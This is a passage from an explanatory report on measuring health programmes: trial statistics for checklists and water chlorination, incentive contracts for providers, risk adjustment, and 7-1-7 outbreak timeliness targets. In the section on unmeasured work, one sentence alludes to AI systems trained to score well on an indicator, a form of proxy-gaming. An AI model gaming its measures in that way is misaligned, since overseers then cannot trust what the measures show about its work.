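Suppose staff use the checklist at 60% of births with the programme and at none without it. If practice improves by 24 points on average, and all of that comes from the births with the checklist, the improvement at those births must be 24/0.6, or 40 points. Kaplan and colleagues report this figure. Their complier estimate for stillbirths is 14.5 fewer per 1,000.

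The complier estimate is larger by construction and adds no evidence that the effect exists, which is why its p-value is also 0.03. It also assumes that the programme affects deaths only through use of the checklist, much as the Prentice condition assumes that an intervention works only through the surrogate. If a coach also helped a facility improve its referrals, the calculation would attribute the lives this saved to the checklist.

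The stillbirth result deserves limited weight, mainly because it is implausibly large. Before the trials, the facilities averaged about 16 stillbirths per 1,000 births. If the observed facilities were typical, a reduction of 9.8 per 1,000 would mean that the programme prevented about 60% of stillbirths, and the complier estimate would mean that the checklist prevented 90% where staff used it. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Perinatal deaths comprise stillbirths and early newborn deaths, and both fell in the observed months, but the estimated fall in perinatal deaths was at most 2.6 per 1,000, and its interval includes zero. The researchers examined several outcomes in two samples, and only the stillbirth result was significant.

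The checklist could still plausibly prevent stillbirths through more careful use of oxytocin to speed up labour, as Kaplan and colleagues suggest. In BetterBirth, about 70% of observed women in the control facilities received oxytocin before delivery, compared with 32% in the coached ones. Observers were present in both groups, so their presence alone cannot explain the difference. But they may have prompted coached staff to use the checklist more than they otherwise would. If so, the estimate applies to a checklist used with an observer in the room, which no ministry could provide at every birth. Another trial, under way in several countries in sub-Saharan Africa, may settle whether the effect is real.

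### Finding the deaths in water treatment trials

Chlorine kills most of the bacteria and viruses in drinking water, so adding it should reduce diarrhoea and therefore deaths. Lowe, Prathap and colleagues (2026), in *In-line chlorination for drinking water in rural Odisha, India*, measured the first steps in this chain. They installed automatic chlorine dosers in ten villages and compared these villages with ten others. They found chlorine in 51% of tap water samples, and in 78% after they raised the dose. *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination, became 70% less common in tap water but only 47% less common in water stored at home. The study was partly preparation for a larger one that could measure effects on health.

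Trials that measure health usually ask parents whether their children have had diarrhoea, because deaths are too rare. In the control groups of past trials, about 1.7% of young children died each year. At that rate, by the formula that Lilford and colleagues use, a trial would need to follow about 12,700 children in each group for a year to have 80% power to detect a one-quarter reduction in deaths. A trial that randomised whole villages would need even more.

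Kremer, Luby and colleagues reached this scale in *Water Treatment And Child Mortality* (2023) by combining trials. They found 52 randomised trials of water treatment that included children under five, and asked the researchers behind each one how many children had died. The researchers behind 25 trials had never collected this information or no longer had it. Nine researchers did not reply, and one had died. That left 17 trials, and the team excluded two from the main analysis because of contamination in the control group, which usually means some control families also get the treatment. Only five trials had reported deaths in their own analyses. The 15 trials in the main analysis included 25,300 children, almost exactly the number the calculation above requires. The latest version of the paper includes 18 trials.

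Kremer and colleagues compared children within each of the 15 trials and then averaged the comparisons, because simply adding up the deaths would have been misleading. The totals were 170 deaths among 11,701 children with treated water (1.5%) and 339 among 13,599 without it (2.5%), which would suggest 42% lower odds of death with treatment. But the trials differed in length, background mortality and how they divided children between the groups. A trial in a place with high mortality and an unusually large control group would add most of its deaths to the control total even if the treatment did nothing.

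One of their methods, the Peto odds ratio, is designed for rare events. Let O be the number of deaths in a trial's treatment group. Let E be the number expected there if the treatment had no effect, which is the trial's total deaths multiplied by the treatment group's share of the children. If V is the variance of O under the same assumption, the trial's estimate is

ln(odds ratio) = (O − E)/V

and the variance of this estimate is 1/V. Suppose a trial has 1,000 children in each group, with 10 deaths among the treated and 16 among the controls. Then E is 13 and V is about 6.4, which gives an odds ratio of 0.63. On its own this says little, because the 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 1.36. Ten such trials together would narrow it to between 0.49 and 0.80.

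The method also works when nobody in one group died, which is common with rare events and would make an ordinary odds ratio zero or infinite. A trial with no deaths in either group contributes nothing to the estimate. Because the trials tested different treatments in different places, Kremer and colleagues used a random-effects version, which assumes that the true effect varies between trials. If τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, each trial gets a weight of 1/(1/V + τ²), so the largest trials have less influence on the result.

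In the version with 18 trials, Kremer and colleagues estimate that water treatment lowers a young child's odds of dying by 24% (odds ratio 0.76, interval 0.63 to 0.93). A Bayesian model estimates a reduction of 27%, with an expected reduction of 23% in a new study. Any single programme could do much better or worse. In the earlier version, the interval for the odds ratio in a new setting ran from 0.29 to 1.50.

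### More lives saved than diarrhoea predicts

Chlorination reduces child deaths by more than its effect on diarrhoea would suggest, as the charity evaluator GiveWell explained in *Water Quality Interventions* (2022). Chlorination reduces reported diarrhoea by about 23%, and intestinal infections cause about 14.5% of deaths among young children in the poorest countries. If deaths from these infections fell in proportion to diarrhoea, total deaths among these children would fall by 0.23 × 14.5%, or 3.3%. The latest pooled estimate of the reduction in deaths is about seven times as large.

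Part of the explanation may be that official statistics assign each death to a single cause. A child weakened by repeated diarrhoea may die of pneumonia, and the records would list only the pneumonia. Historical evidence supports this idea. When American and European cities cleaned up their water supplies around 1900, deaths from respiratory diseases often fell too, a pattern researchers call the Mills-Reincke phenomenon. Across the historical studies GiveWell reviewed, the median reduction in deaths of young children was about 12%. But those studies are observational, and the cities were changing in many other ways.

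Malnutrition could be the link, since diarrhoea may stunt children and leave them vulnerable to other infections. The trials offer little support for this. Five of the six that measured growth found no effect on it, but four of those five also found no effect on diarrhoea, so they could hardly have shown whether reducing diarrhoea improves growth.

Reported diarrhoea may also be a poor measure of dangerous diarrhoea. Parents count every mild episode, and clean water might prevent a larger share of severe episodes than of mild ones. *Impact on childhood mortality of interventions to improve drinking water* (Sharma Waddington, Masset and colleagues, 2023) pooled randomised and non-randomised studies of water, sanitation and hygiene, and found some evidence for this. The odds of death from diarrhoea were 45% lower with these interventions, about twice the usual reduction in reported diarrhoea.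 Using GiveWell's figure for the share of deaths caused by intestinal infections, this would reduce total deaths by about 6.5%. The odds of death from any cause were 17% lower, so more than half of that reduction would still have to come from fewer deaths from other diseases.

Parents who have received free chlorine may, out of politeness, report less diarrhoea than their children had. If so, the true reduction in diarrhoea is smaller than 23%, and the fall in deaths is even harder to explain.

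The remaining possibility is that the estimate for deaths is too high. To see how large an effect was believable, GiveWell generously assumed that chlorination reduces deaths from every infectious and nutritional cause by the same percentage as it reduces diarrhoea. For automatic dosers in Kenya, this gave a maximum reduction of 11% in all deaths of young children, less than half the pooled estimate.

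### Disputes over the pooled estimate

GiveWell also questioned which trials belonged in the average. Many provided soap, safe storage containers or filters as well as chlorine, and small trials with disappointing results might have gone unpublished. It therefore pooled only five chlorination trials, each at least a year long, and estimated a 14% reduction, with an interval from a 32% reduction to a 10% increase. GiveWell left out another trial, of chlorine dispensers in Kenya, because it considered the effect implausibly large. The caution is understandable, but excluding a trial because of its result can also bias the average.

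In *Evaluation 1 of "Water Treatment and Child Mortality"*, Sharma Waddington and Masset (2024) raised further objections to the version with 18 trials. That version omitted at least two small, apparently eligible trials in which more children had died with water treatment than without it. Half of the trials' odds ratios had changed by 0.04 or more since the previous draft, without explanation. Some trials had combined water treatment with cookstoves or sanitation, which could prevent deaths on their own. Sharma Waddington and Masset also noted that one member of Kremer's team sat on the board of Evidence Action, a charity that runs chlorine dispensers and supplied some of the cost data.

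Więcek, Maertens and colleagues (2024) published a formal response, and the original paper already addresses some of these concerns. Kremer and colleagues found that the reported effect on diarrhoea was much the same in trials with and without death counts, which makes it less likely that the missing trials were the unsuccessful ones. The result also remained significant in a simulation that added 15 imaginary short trials with no effect. The five trials that had published their death counts gave a similar odds ratio of 0.67, though with an interval from 0.41 to 1.11. The team also listed which of the trials its own members had run and declared no financial interest in the results. These checks are reassuring about missing trials, but they do not separate the effect of chlorine from that of soap or a cookstove.

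The team's correction for unsuccessful trials that may have gone unpublished lowers the reduction to 17% (interval 8% to 26%). The cautious estimates are then 14% and 17%, four or five times the 3.3% predicted from reported diarrhoea. The two estimates are not independent, because they share many trials, and GiveWell's interval includes both 3.3% and zero. Reported diarrhoea probably understates how many lives clean water saves, but nobody knows by how much. This matters beyond the trials because, as Sharma Waddington and Masset point out, global estimates of the harm from unsafe water rely on reported illness.

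### Combining the two kinds of evidence

A funder must decide how much to trust the direct estimate from deaths and how much to trust the indirect one from diarrhoea. Witold Więcek, one of Kremer's co-authors, discussed an attempt to combine them in *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023). Two outside analysts, Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, had estimated how much a Kenyan dispenser programme reduces child deaths. The direct evidence suggested a reduction of about 8% and the indirect evidence 3.5%. They weighted each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which gave the more precise indirect estimate three quarters of the weight, and arrived at 4.6%.

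Więcek thought it should be the other way round, because deaths are the outcome that matters and are easy to define and verify. The indirect estimate requires assumptions about how accurately parents report diarrhoea, how many other diseases clean water prevents, and whether it prevents severe cases more often than mild ones. The objection is persuasive because the variance of the indirect estimate depends on how confident the analysts were in these assumptions, and they said they chose some of the ranges for them arbitrarily. The variance of an estimate based on a surrogate index depends on analysts' confidence in the same way.

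GiveWell's analyst replied in the comments that the direct evidence could also be biased. Few of the trials had set out to measure deaths, and researchers may have had more contact with treated families than with untreated families. GiveWell continued to base its estimate on death counts, but adjusted it downwards.

Even when death counts are accurate, frequent visits can make a trial's results a poor guide to what an ordinary programme would achieve. Sharma Waddington and Masset observe that much of the evidence for household chlorination comes from studies in which staff visited families at least every two weeks. A review that Lowe and colleagues cite found that 47% of households used the chlorine on average, but only 11% did in studies with less than one visit a month. The trials may therefore have prevented deaths that an ordinary programme, with fewer visits, would not. Such a programme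 could not detect this shortfall by counting deaths, but it could test a sample of household water for chlorine.

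## Judging implementers on actions or on results

The best measure of an intervention can be a poor measure of the person implementing it. Kremer and colleagues needed data on 25,300 children to estimate how much water treatment reduces child mortality. By their estimates, a village with 100 young children would lose about 1.7 of them a year without treated water and 1.3 with it. A year's deaths in one village are therefore almost useless for judging whether the person in charge of the chlorine dispenser kept it full. Testing the villagers' water for chlorine is a much better way to judge her work, but it can't show that chlorine saves lives.

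### Effort and luck

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a health ministry, pays an agent, such as a hospital manager, whose effort it cannot observe directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use a model that, for a single task, reduces to

result = e + ε

Here e is the manager's effort, measured by how much it adds to the result, and ε is everything else that affects the result, including luck and other people's behaviour. ε has mean zero and variance σ². The ministry pays a salary plus b times the result. "Pay" can stand for any reward or penalty that depends on the result, such as promotion or next year's budget.

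Effort costs the manager ce²/2, so each additional unit is harder than the one before. She works until the cost of another unit, ce, equals the reward for it, b, which gives e = b/c. A larger b makes her work harder, but it also exposes her income to luck. If r is her aversion to risk, she would give up rb²σ²/2 to be rid of that exposure, and the ministry has to add this amount to her salary or she will take another job. Their combined gain is

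e − ce²/2 − rb²σ²/2

Substituting e = b/c and choosing b to make the gain as large as possible gives

b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)

Suppose r and c are both 1. σ² might be 0.25 for the share of women who receive the correct treatment, which depends mostly on the manager and her staff. It might be 9 for deaths, which also depend on floods, when families seek help, and chance.

| | Correct treatment (σ² = 0.25) | Deaths (σ² = 9) |
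|---|---|---|
| Best weight on the measure, b | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Manager's effort at that weight | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Combined gain at that weight | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Combined gain if b is 0.80 | 0.40 | −2.40 |

In this model, a flat salary gives a gain of zero. A ministry that put the heavier weight on deaths would do worse than that, because it would be paying mainly to compensate the manager for risk.

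The case for judging results is stronger when an official is responsible for many places. If luck is independent across 36 districts, averaging their results divides the variance by 36, from 9 to 0.25, and the best weight returns to 0.80. The effects of a drought or an epidemic that hits all 36 would not average out. Still, it is fairer to judge a minister on national maternal mortality than a manager on the deaths in her hospital.

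### Which measures belong in a contract

The model assumes that pay rises in a straight line with the result. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, drops this assumption and derives the best contract of any shape for an agent who chooses between high and low effort. How pay varies with the result then depends only on the likelihood ratio, the probability of that result under high effort divided by its probability under low effort. The agent gets a bonus when the ratio is above 1 and a penalty when it is below 1, and both are larger when the result is stronger evidence about effort.

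Suppose a careful hospital averages two maternal deaths a year and a careless one averages four. A year with four deaths is about 2.2 times as likely at the careless hospital as at the careful one, which would justify a small penalty at most. Now suppose an auditor reads the notes of 20 women with haemorrhages, and that careful staff treat 80% of such cases correctly and careless staff 50%. Finding exactly ten correct treatments is about 87 times as likely at the careless hospital.

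When should the ministry add another measure to the contract? Under Holmström's informativeness principle, which he published in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), a measure y is worth adding if and only if it carries information about the agent's effort beyond what the existing measure x already provides. It adds nothing if the joint distribution of the two can be written as

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) × h(y | x)

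because effort then affects y only through x. Holmström's example is burglary insurance. If a householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes, the policy should make her pay a fixed amount after any break-in and cover the rest of the loss, however large. Similarly, a bus company's maintenance may affect whether the brakes fail but not how many people are standing at the bus stop. A regulator that wants to encourage maintenance should then penalise the brake failure and not the number of casualties.

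This differs from the controllability principle in accounting, under which people should answer only for what they can control. If deaths rose everywhere because of an epidemic, figures from neighbouring districts would help the ministry to separate the manager's effort from her luck, but a strict reading of the principle would forbid their use because she has no influence over them. Holmström therefore interprets the principle to mean that pay should depend on the most informative measure available. Even a measure that the manager controls completely, such as how many training certificates her staff hold, may add nothing if an auditor already knows how well the staff treat patients.

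According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018), economists consider the principle the most robust result in this field, and the paper extends it to cases the original proof did not cover. The principle is less decisive in practice because an informative measure may add very little. If the treatment audit and the death count in the table have independent errors, the best contract weights them by the inverse of their variances, or 36 to 1 in favor of the audit. Adding deaths to the audit raises the best overall weight on measured performance only from 0.800 to 0.804, so the death data may not be worth collecting if they cost anything. But this calculation assumes that both measures reflect the same effort, and deaths may also reflect work that the auditor does not see.

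### Work that nobody measures

Most implementers have several tasks. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model, how hard a person finds the work depends on the total attention they give to all their tasks, so a larger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. Their example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and written and spoken expression, which the tests did not measure.

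Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even if one task has a good, objective measure and people respond strongly to bonuses. The harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the case for rewarding the task that is easy to measure. This conclusion depends on people doing a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If someone would otherwise do nothing, a bonus that distorts how they divide their effort could be better than no bonus.

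A target can draw effort away from work it doesn't measure. One hospital moved nurses from its recovery ward to meet a 30-minute treatment target, and an agency with a target for reporting outbreaks quickly could neglect the investigation that follows. Developers face a similar difficulty when they train an AI system to score well on an indicator.

People can also falsify the measure. Holmström and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils answers to a state test. Holmström's lecture cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. He had seen a milder version at 23, when a Finnish conglomerate hired him to implement a planning model to help head office allocate investment. Factory staff wanted to know which numbers to give him to get their own factory enough money, and he eventually recommended abandoning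 the project.

One remedy, which Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, is to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to somebody else. For example, a hospital could pay its ambulance contractor for fast journeys and pay its midwives a salary. Another remedy is to restrict behaviour directly, for example by setting a minimum number of nurses on the recovery ward.

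The problem of neglect is also a reason to measure results, because a death counts whichever task somebody neglected. A manager judged on all deaths in the hospital would have less reason to strip the recovery ward. But maternal mortality, though a broad measure, excludes newborn deaths and lasting injuries, and a manager can reduce it by sending the sickest women elsewhere. *The Theory of Value‐Based Payment Incentives and Their Application to Health Care* argues that health care payments should generally put more weight on process measures backed by good evidence than on outcomes. That seems sensible where the evidence is strong and the measures cover most of what matters, but less convincing for a score like BetterBirth's, which could rise a lot through clean towels and temperature readings.

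### Paying for care or for health in Karnataka

Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, tested the two kinds of contract in maternity care in India. The experiment took place in rural Karnataka, and J-PAL's *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes how it worked. The participants were 135 private providers of maternity care who handled at least two deliveries a month. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

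- 38 received an input contract, which rewarded actions. It paid them for giving more of the recommended care than a set baseline, in five areas running from pregnancy to care of the newborn.
- 53 received an output contract, which rewarded results. It paid them for keeping three complications below a baseline: heavy bleeding after birth, pre-eclampsia (a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure) and sepsis. They also received a bonus if none of their newborn patients died.
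- 44 received no incentive payments.

All three groups received official guidelines on good maternity care, so the contracts changed the providers' incentives and not their access to this advice. To discourage neglect, each contract covered all the major actions or results in maternity care. A provider could earn up to about $2,700, just over 15% of a specialist doctor's salary in the state. About a year later, the researchers surveyed 2,895 women who had recently given birth.

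Both contracts reduced heavy bleeding by similar amounts, which J-PAL puts at between a fifth and a quarter. One likely reason is that both groups gave more drugs to prevent it. The published analysis supersedes an earlier summary from 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. *Improving maternal and child health programmes in India*, as that summary is titled, reported a 28% reduction under the input contract and none under the output contract.

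The output contract cost about four times as much as the input contract, with average payments of $1,033 and $252 respectively, according to J-PAL. The health gains were similar, so the input contract was better value in this experiment, although the cost ratio partly depends on the prices the researchers chose for each action and result.

Chance may also have raised the cost. J-PAL's figures imply that about 37% of women in the comparison group bled heavily, and the survey covered about 21 women per provider. With so few women, chance would typically move a provider's bleeding rate by about ten percentage points, more than the effect of either contract. If the researchers based payments on these births, some providers would have earned money because fewer of their patients happened to bleed heavily, and no provider had to pay money back when more did.

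The experiment could compare the contracts only because bleeding is so common. In 2013, Karnataka had 144 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, so the researchers would expect about four among 2,895 births, spread over three groups. No contract based on maternal deaths could have worked at this scale. Newborn deaths are more common, at 25 per 1,000, but the bonus for having no newborn deaths would still have depended mostly on chance. If the bonus covered 21 births, a provider with average risk would earn it 59% of the time, and one who halved the risk would earn it 77% of the time. Neither contract had a detectable effect on newborn deaths. Providers told the researchers that deaths after birth depended largely on what families did at home.

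The main argument for output contracts is that they let providers choose their own methods. This should matter most when providers know things the contract's writer doesn't. The results offer some support for this. Providers with different qualifications did equally well under the input contract, while Mohanan and colleagues report that those with advanced qualifications "may have performed better" under the output contract. Only 53 providers were on that contract, so this finding should be tested before it guides policy. If it is right, a payer might specify actions for a village midwife and give an experienced obstetrician more freedom.

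### Counting deliveries in Gujarat

The Karnataka researchers could attribute the fall in bleeding to the contracts because they had assigned them at random. The state government of Gujarat introduced a much larger payment scheme without random assignment. Under the Chiranjeevi Yojana, or "long life scheme", it paid private obstetricians to deliver poor women's babies free of charge. The scheme started in five disadvantaged districts in December 2005, and the government decided to extend it across the state from January 2007. *Maternal Health in Gujarat, India* reports a fixed payment of $4,487 per 100 deliveries, regardless of how many were complicated. Doctors therefore gained nothing by performing unnecessary caesareans, though they could save money by avoiding difficult cases.

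The number of deliveries was a reasonable measure of how much work each doctor did but a poor measure of the scheme's effect, because many of the women might have given birth in a hospital anyway. *Saving mothers and newborns through an innovative partnership with private sector obstetricians* (2009), a descriptive study, reported more than 269,000 deliveries in two years and estimated how many lives the scheme had potentially saved. The delivery count cannot show what would have happened without the payments.

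Self-selection and existing trends can both make such a scheme look better than it is. Women who use a free hospital service may live closer to it, know more about it or be more willing to seek care, and they might have had safer births anyway. *Mortality Impact Evaluation of “Chiranjeevi Scheme”* (Mavalankar, Sankara Raman and Ramani, 2014) compared women who used the scheme with eligible women who did not. It found fewer deaths of mothers and babies among the users, but too few deaths for the difference to be statistically significant. Even a significant difference could have come from the kind of women who signed up. Hospital births were also already becoming more common across Gujarat, so a before-and-after comparison would credit the scheme with the whole increase. 3ie says that the earlier evaluations that found large effects did not account for these problems.

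Bauhoff, Mohanan and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of the Chiranjeevi Yojana Program on Institutional Deliveries and Birth Outcomes*, tried to correct for both with a survey of 5,597 households and a method called difference-in-differences. The estimated effect is

(change where the programme operates) − (change in the comparison areas)

Suppose hospital births rise from 50% to 65% in districts with a programme and from 55% to 68% in districts without one. A before-and-after comparison would put the programme's effect at 15 percentage points, but subtracting the other districts' 13-point rise leaves two. Counting every woman in a district, not only those who use the programme, also reduces self-selection bias. Counterview (2013), an Indian news site, quotes the researchers' estimate for Gujarat of 2.42 percentage points more births in hospitals and clinics, which was not statistically significant.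 They also found no change in complications.

de Costa, Vora and colleagues (2015), in *Gujarat's Chiranjeevi Yojana*, objected that the five early districts differed socially and economically from the 21 that joined later. (One of them, Dileep Mavalankar, had also worked on the earlier mortality evaluation.) A constant difference between districts would cancel out in this method. The objection matters if hospital births would have grown at a different rate in the early districts even without the scheme, which is plausible because the government had chosen them for being disadvantaged.

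Their other objection is that the sample was too small. They estimate that the survey included only about 50 births per district per year. Only the early districts had the scheme for little more than a year, which would give about 250 births from that period. The typical error on a percentage from 250 births is about three points, already larger than the estimated effect, and the error on a difference between changes is larger still. The evaluation therefore gives good reason to distrust the earlier claims of large effects, but it cannot rule out a modest benefit. According to 3ie, the researchers used their findings to persuade Karnataka's government not to expand a similar scheme, which had also shown no significant effect.

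### Comparison groups and risk adjustment

A ministry that judges managers on results can use other hospitals as a comparison group. How much this helps depends on where the noise comes from. Suppose σ² is 9 for the district hospital's results, of which 8 comes from events that affect the whole region, such as floods, and 1 from local chance. Subtracting the results of a similar neighbour removes the regional part but adds the neighbour's own chance variation. This leaves a variance of 2, so the best weight on results rises from 0.10 to 0.33.

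If only 1 of the 9 units of variance is regional and the other 8 are local chance, the same subtraction raises the variance to 16 and lowers the best weight to 0.06. Subtracting the average of many neighbours would add little noise, but it could remove only the regional part, leaving a variance of about 8. When a hospital has two or four deaths a year, much of the variation is local chance, so comparison groups help less with rare harms than with common ones.

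Holmström warns that ranking people who work together can also harm cooperation or encourage collusion. A hospital that competes with its neighbours for a bonus may be slower to lend them surgeons or blood.

Hospitals may also treat patients who are more or less likely to die whatever the staff do. Risk adjustment tries to correct for this. An analyst uses past records to estimate each patient's risk from traits such as age, previous illness and condition on arrival, adds these risks to get the expected number of deaths, and divides the actual number by it. In this hypothetical example, each hospital treats 1,000 women with complications:

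| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Women at low risk (0.5% expected to die) | 800 | 950 |
| Women at high risk (5% expected to die) | 200 | 50 |
| Expected deaths | 14 | 7.25 |
| Actual deaths | 14 | 9 |
| Crude death rate | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Actual deaths divided by expected | 1.00 | 1.24 |

Hospital A has the higher death rate because it treats more women at high risk. After adjustment for this risk, hospital A does as well as expected and hospital B looks 24% worse. Hospitals don't control their patients' condition, but under the informativeness principle the assessment should include it because it helps to distinguish poor care from difficult cases. The adjustment also gives hospitals less reason to turn away the sickest women.

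Risk adjustment does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from small numbers. The 95% interval for hospital B's ratio runs from about 0.6 to 2.4, so its care could be much better than average or much worse. Risk adjustment also cannot correct for risks that nobody recorded. If the women at hospital A had travelled further and lost more blood on the way, a model based on age and previous illness would attribute the effects of the delay to the hospital's care.

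An analyst should normally adjust for a woman's condition when she arrives, not her condition an hour later. If she deteriorates because nobody treats her, counting her as a high-risk patient would hide the failure that the ministry wants to detect. Hospital staff often record the risk factors themselves and can improve the hospital's ratio by describing patients as sicker than they are, so an auditor needs to check a sample of the records.

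## Measuring how fast a system detects and responds

Detection and response times need less risk adjustment than deaths do, because they apply only once an emergency has begun. A public health agency cannot control whether a new virus reaches its country, but it has a lot of influence over how quickly the country detects the virus and responds. These times are system-performance indicators, like the wait for treatment in a maternity ward.

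An agency's speed can be measured only on real outbreaks, so a year without one doesn't affect its record. Evaluators can use small outbreaks as well as deadly ones, which gives them many cases to measure. Uganda activated its emergency operations centre for 282 emergencies between 2018 and 2022 (Fieldhouse, Nakiire and colleagues, 2024, *How feasible or useful are timeliness metrics*). However, an agency has only partial control over its speed, because patients may wait before they see a doctor.

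### What a week's delay costs

Early in an outbreak, each case leads to others, so the number of new infections tends to grow by a constant factor in each time period. If it doubles every d days, delaying the response by t days multiplies it by 2^(t/d).

Suppose new infections double every seven days until the response begins, and halve every seven days afterwards. If the response begins when there are 10 new infections a day, the outbreak will infect about 200 people in total. If it begins a week later, when there are 20 new infections a day, the outbreak will infect about 400. If one in ten infected people dies, that week of delay results in about 20 more deaths, and a second week would add about another 40.

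In this model, a week's delay has the same effect whether it happens before a doctor recognises the disease or while investigators wait for a vehicle. The size of the effect depends heavily on how fast the disease spreads. A week's delay quadruples an outbreak that doubles every three and a half days, but adds only 19% to one that doubles every four weeks.

### The 7-1-7 target

In *7-1-7*, Frieden, Lee and colleagues (2021) proposed a single target for every suspected outbreak: seven days to detect it, one day to notify the health authorities and seven days to complete the early response. They argued that existing assessments looked at separate parts of a health system, such as its laboratories, rather than at how well the whole system performed. They also wanted a target simple enough for politicians and donors to remember, like the United Nations' 90-90-90 goal for HIV testing and treatment.

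Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, define the four dates that officials need:

| Date | Definition |
|---|---|
| Emergence | For a disease not normally present, the day the first known case developed symptoms. For one that is always present, the day cases rose a set amount above their usual level. For other events, the day the threat met the country's criteria for reporting. |
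| Detection | The day anybody first recorded the event, in any system |
| Notification | The day a health authority responsible for acting first received a report |
| Early response complete | The day staff completed the last of seven actions |

The seven actions are to:

- start an investigation or send a team
- analyse the cases and assess the risk
- confirm the cause in a laboratory
- begin treatment and infection control in health facilities
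- begin countermeasures in the community
- begin informing and involving the public
- set up a way to coordinate the response

Several of these actions count as complete as soon as they begin, so a vaccination campaign would count as complete on its first day even if it had reached hardly anyone. The last part of the target therefore measures how quickly a broad response starts, not whether it stops the outbreak.

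The limits of seven, one and seven days partly reflect a judgement about what countries can achieve. The 7-1-7 Alliance, a partnership that promotes the target, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the target's designers started from a study of 296 African outbreaks, in which the median time was eight days to detection and three to notification. They compared these figures with the incubation periods of epidemic diseases. They had less published data on responses. An outbreak that doubled weekly would still grow more than fourfold in the 15 days the target allows.

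Officials also record what delayed each stage (bottlenecks) and what sped it up (enablers). Bochner and colleagues collected these as free text and sorted 129 bottlenecks into 26 categories. Health workers' failure to suspect the disease accounted for 29% of the bottlenecks in detection. The most common bottleneck in notification was that whoever found the outbreak did not tell the right authority, and the most common in response was a lack of readily available money and other resources.

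This record may be more useful to a manager than the score. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) reports that a refugee camp in Thailand detected an outbreak of diarrhoea late because charity staff used the wrong channels to contact local health officials. The authorities promptly introduced new rules for sharing data. In Nigeria, a fund that released money quickly for investigations reduced the median time to respond from six days to two.

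### How often countries meet it

The first multi-country study, by Bochner and colleagues, covered 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. *Implementing the 7-1-7 target to improve epidemic preparedness and response in Uganda* (Kakooza, Lamorde and colleagues, 2025) covers 42 events in Uganda from October 2021 to December 2022. Larger studies of Thailand (Watakulsin and colleagues) and Liberia (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*) cover January 2024 to June 2025.

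| | Events | Detected in 7 days | Notified in 1 day | Response in 7 days | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–2022 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Uganda, 2021–2022 | 42 | 52% | 74% | 45% | 24% |
| Liberia, 2024–2025 | 134 | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| Thailand, 2024–2025 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

The last column is low partly because an event fails if it misses any one of the three targets. If the three stages were independent, the five countries would have met all three targets in 0.54 × 0.71 × 0.49, or 19%, of events. They did somewhat better, which suggests that a system that is quick at one stage tends to be quick at the others.

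A country's score can change because a different disease is spreading. The kinds of outbreak differ too much for Liberia's 43% to show that it outperforms the five countries, or that it has improved since it was one of them. In the five-country study, officials met the whole target in 6 of 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, but in none of 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases, such as measles. In Liberia, 81 of the 134 events were mpox, for which a single suspected case is enough to raise an alert.

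Thailand's 50% figure covers only the 827 events with all the necessary dates. The share would be 29% if every event with missing dates had failed, and 71% if every one had succeeded.

International bodies have adopted the target quickly. The 7-1-7 Alliance reports that WHO made it a joint outcome indicator in its programme of work for 2025–2028, and that the Pandemic Fund, which gives countries grants for preparedness, included it in its results framework. The indicator measures what health systems do, not how many people fall ill or die, although WHO calls it an outcome indicator. WHO also recommends "early action reviews", in which officials use the target during an outbreak to find delays.

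### Outbreaks missing from the count

Nobody can time the detection of an outbreak that nobody detects. These outbreaks are missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so a country with poor surveillance can score well on the few it finds. Better surveillance can even lower the score. In this hypothetical country, 100 outbreaks begin each year:

| | Before | After better surveillance |
|---|---|---|
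| Outbreaks detected at all | 40 | 70 |
| Outbreaks detected within seven days | 30 | 42 |
| Score (timely share of those detected) | 75% | 60% |
| Timely share of all outbreaks | 30% | 42% |

The country now catches 12 more outbreaks in time, but its score falls by 15 points because it also finds slow-moving outbreaks that it used to miss. It also appears to have 75% more outbreaks. Developers who improve their monitoring of AI incidents can expect the same effect. An evaluator could estimate how many outbreaks were missed through a separate search, such as testing blood samples for past infections, but the 7-1-7 target does not require this.

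Studies also leave out events with poor records. Fieldhouse and colleagues identified 129 Ugandan outbreaks that affected more than one sector, such as people and livestock, but 47 of them lacked complete documentation. If overstretched teams keep worse records and also respond more slowly, the remaining outbreaks will make responses look faster than they were. In the five-country study, officials chose which events to review partly according to what data they had, so the 27% is not an estimate for all outbreaks in those countries. Liberia's later study has much less of this problem because officials had assessed 134 of the 138 events on record.

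### Choosing the dates

Officials usually have to work out the date of emergence afterwards, from patients' memories and clinic records. Only about 60–70% of the Ugandan reports that Fieldhouse and colleagues examined gave a start date. Errors in this date probably make detection look faster than it was, because the earliest cases are the easiest to miss, and investigators who miss them measure from a later case.

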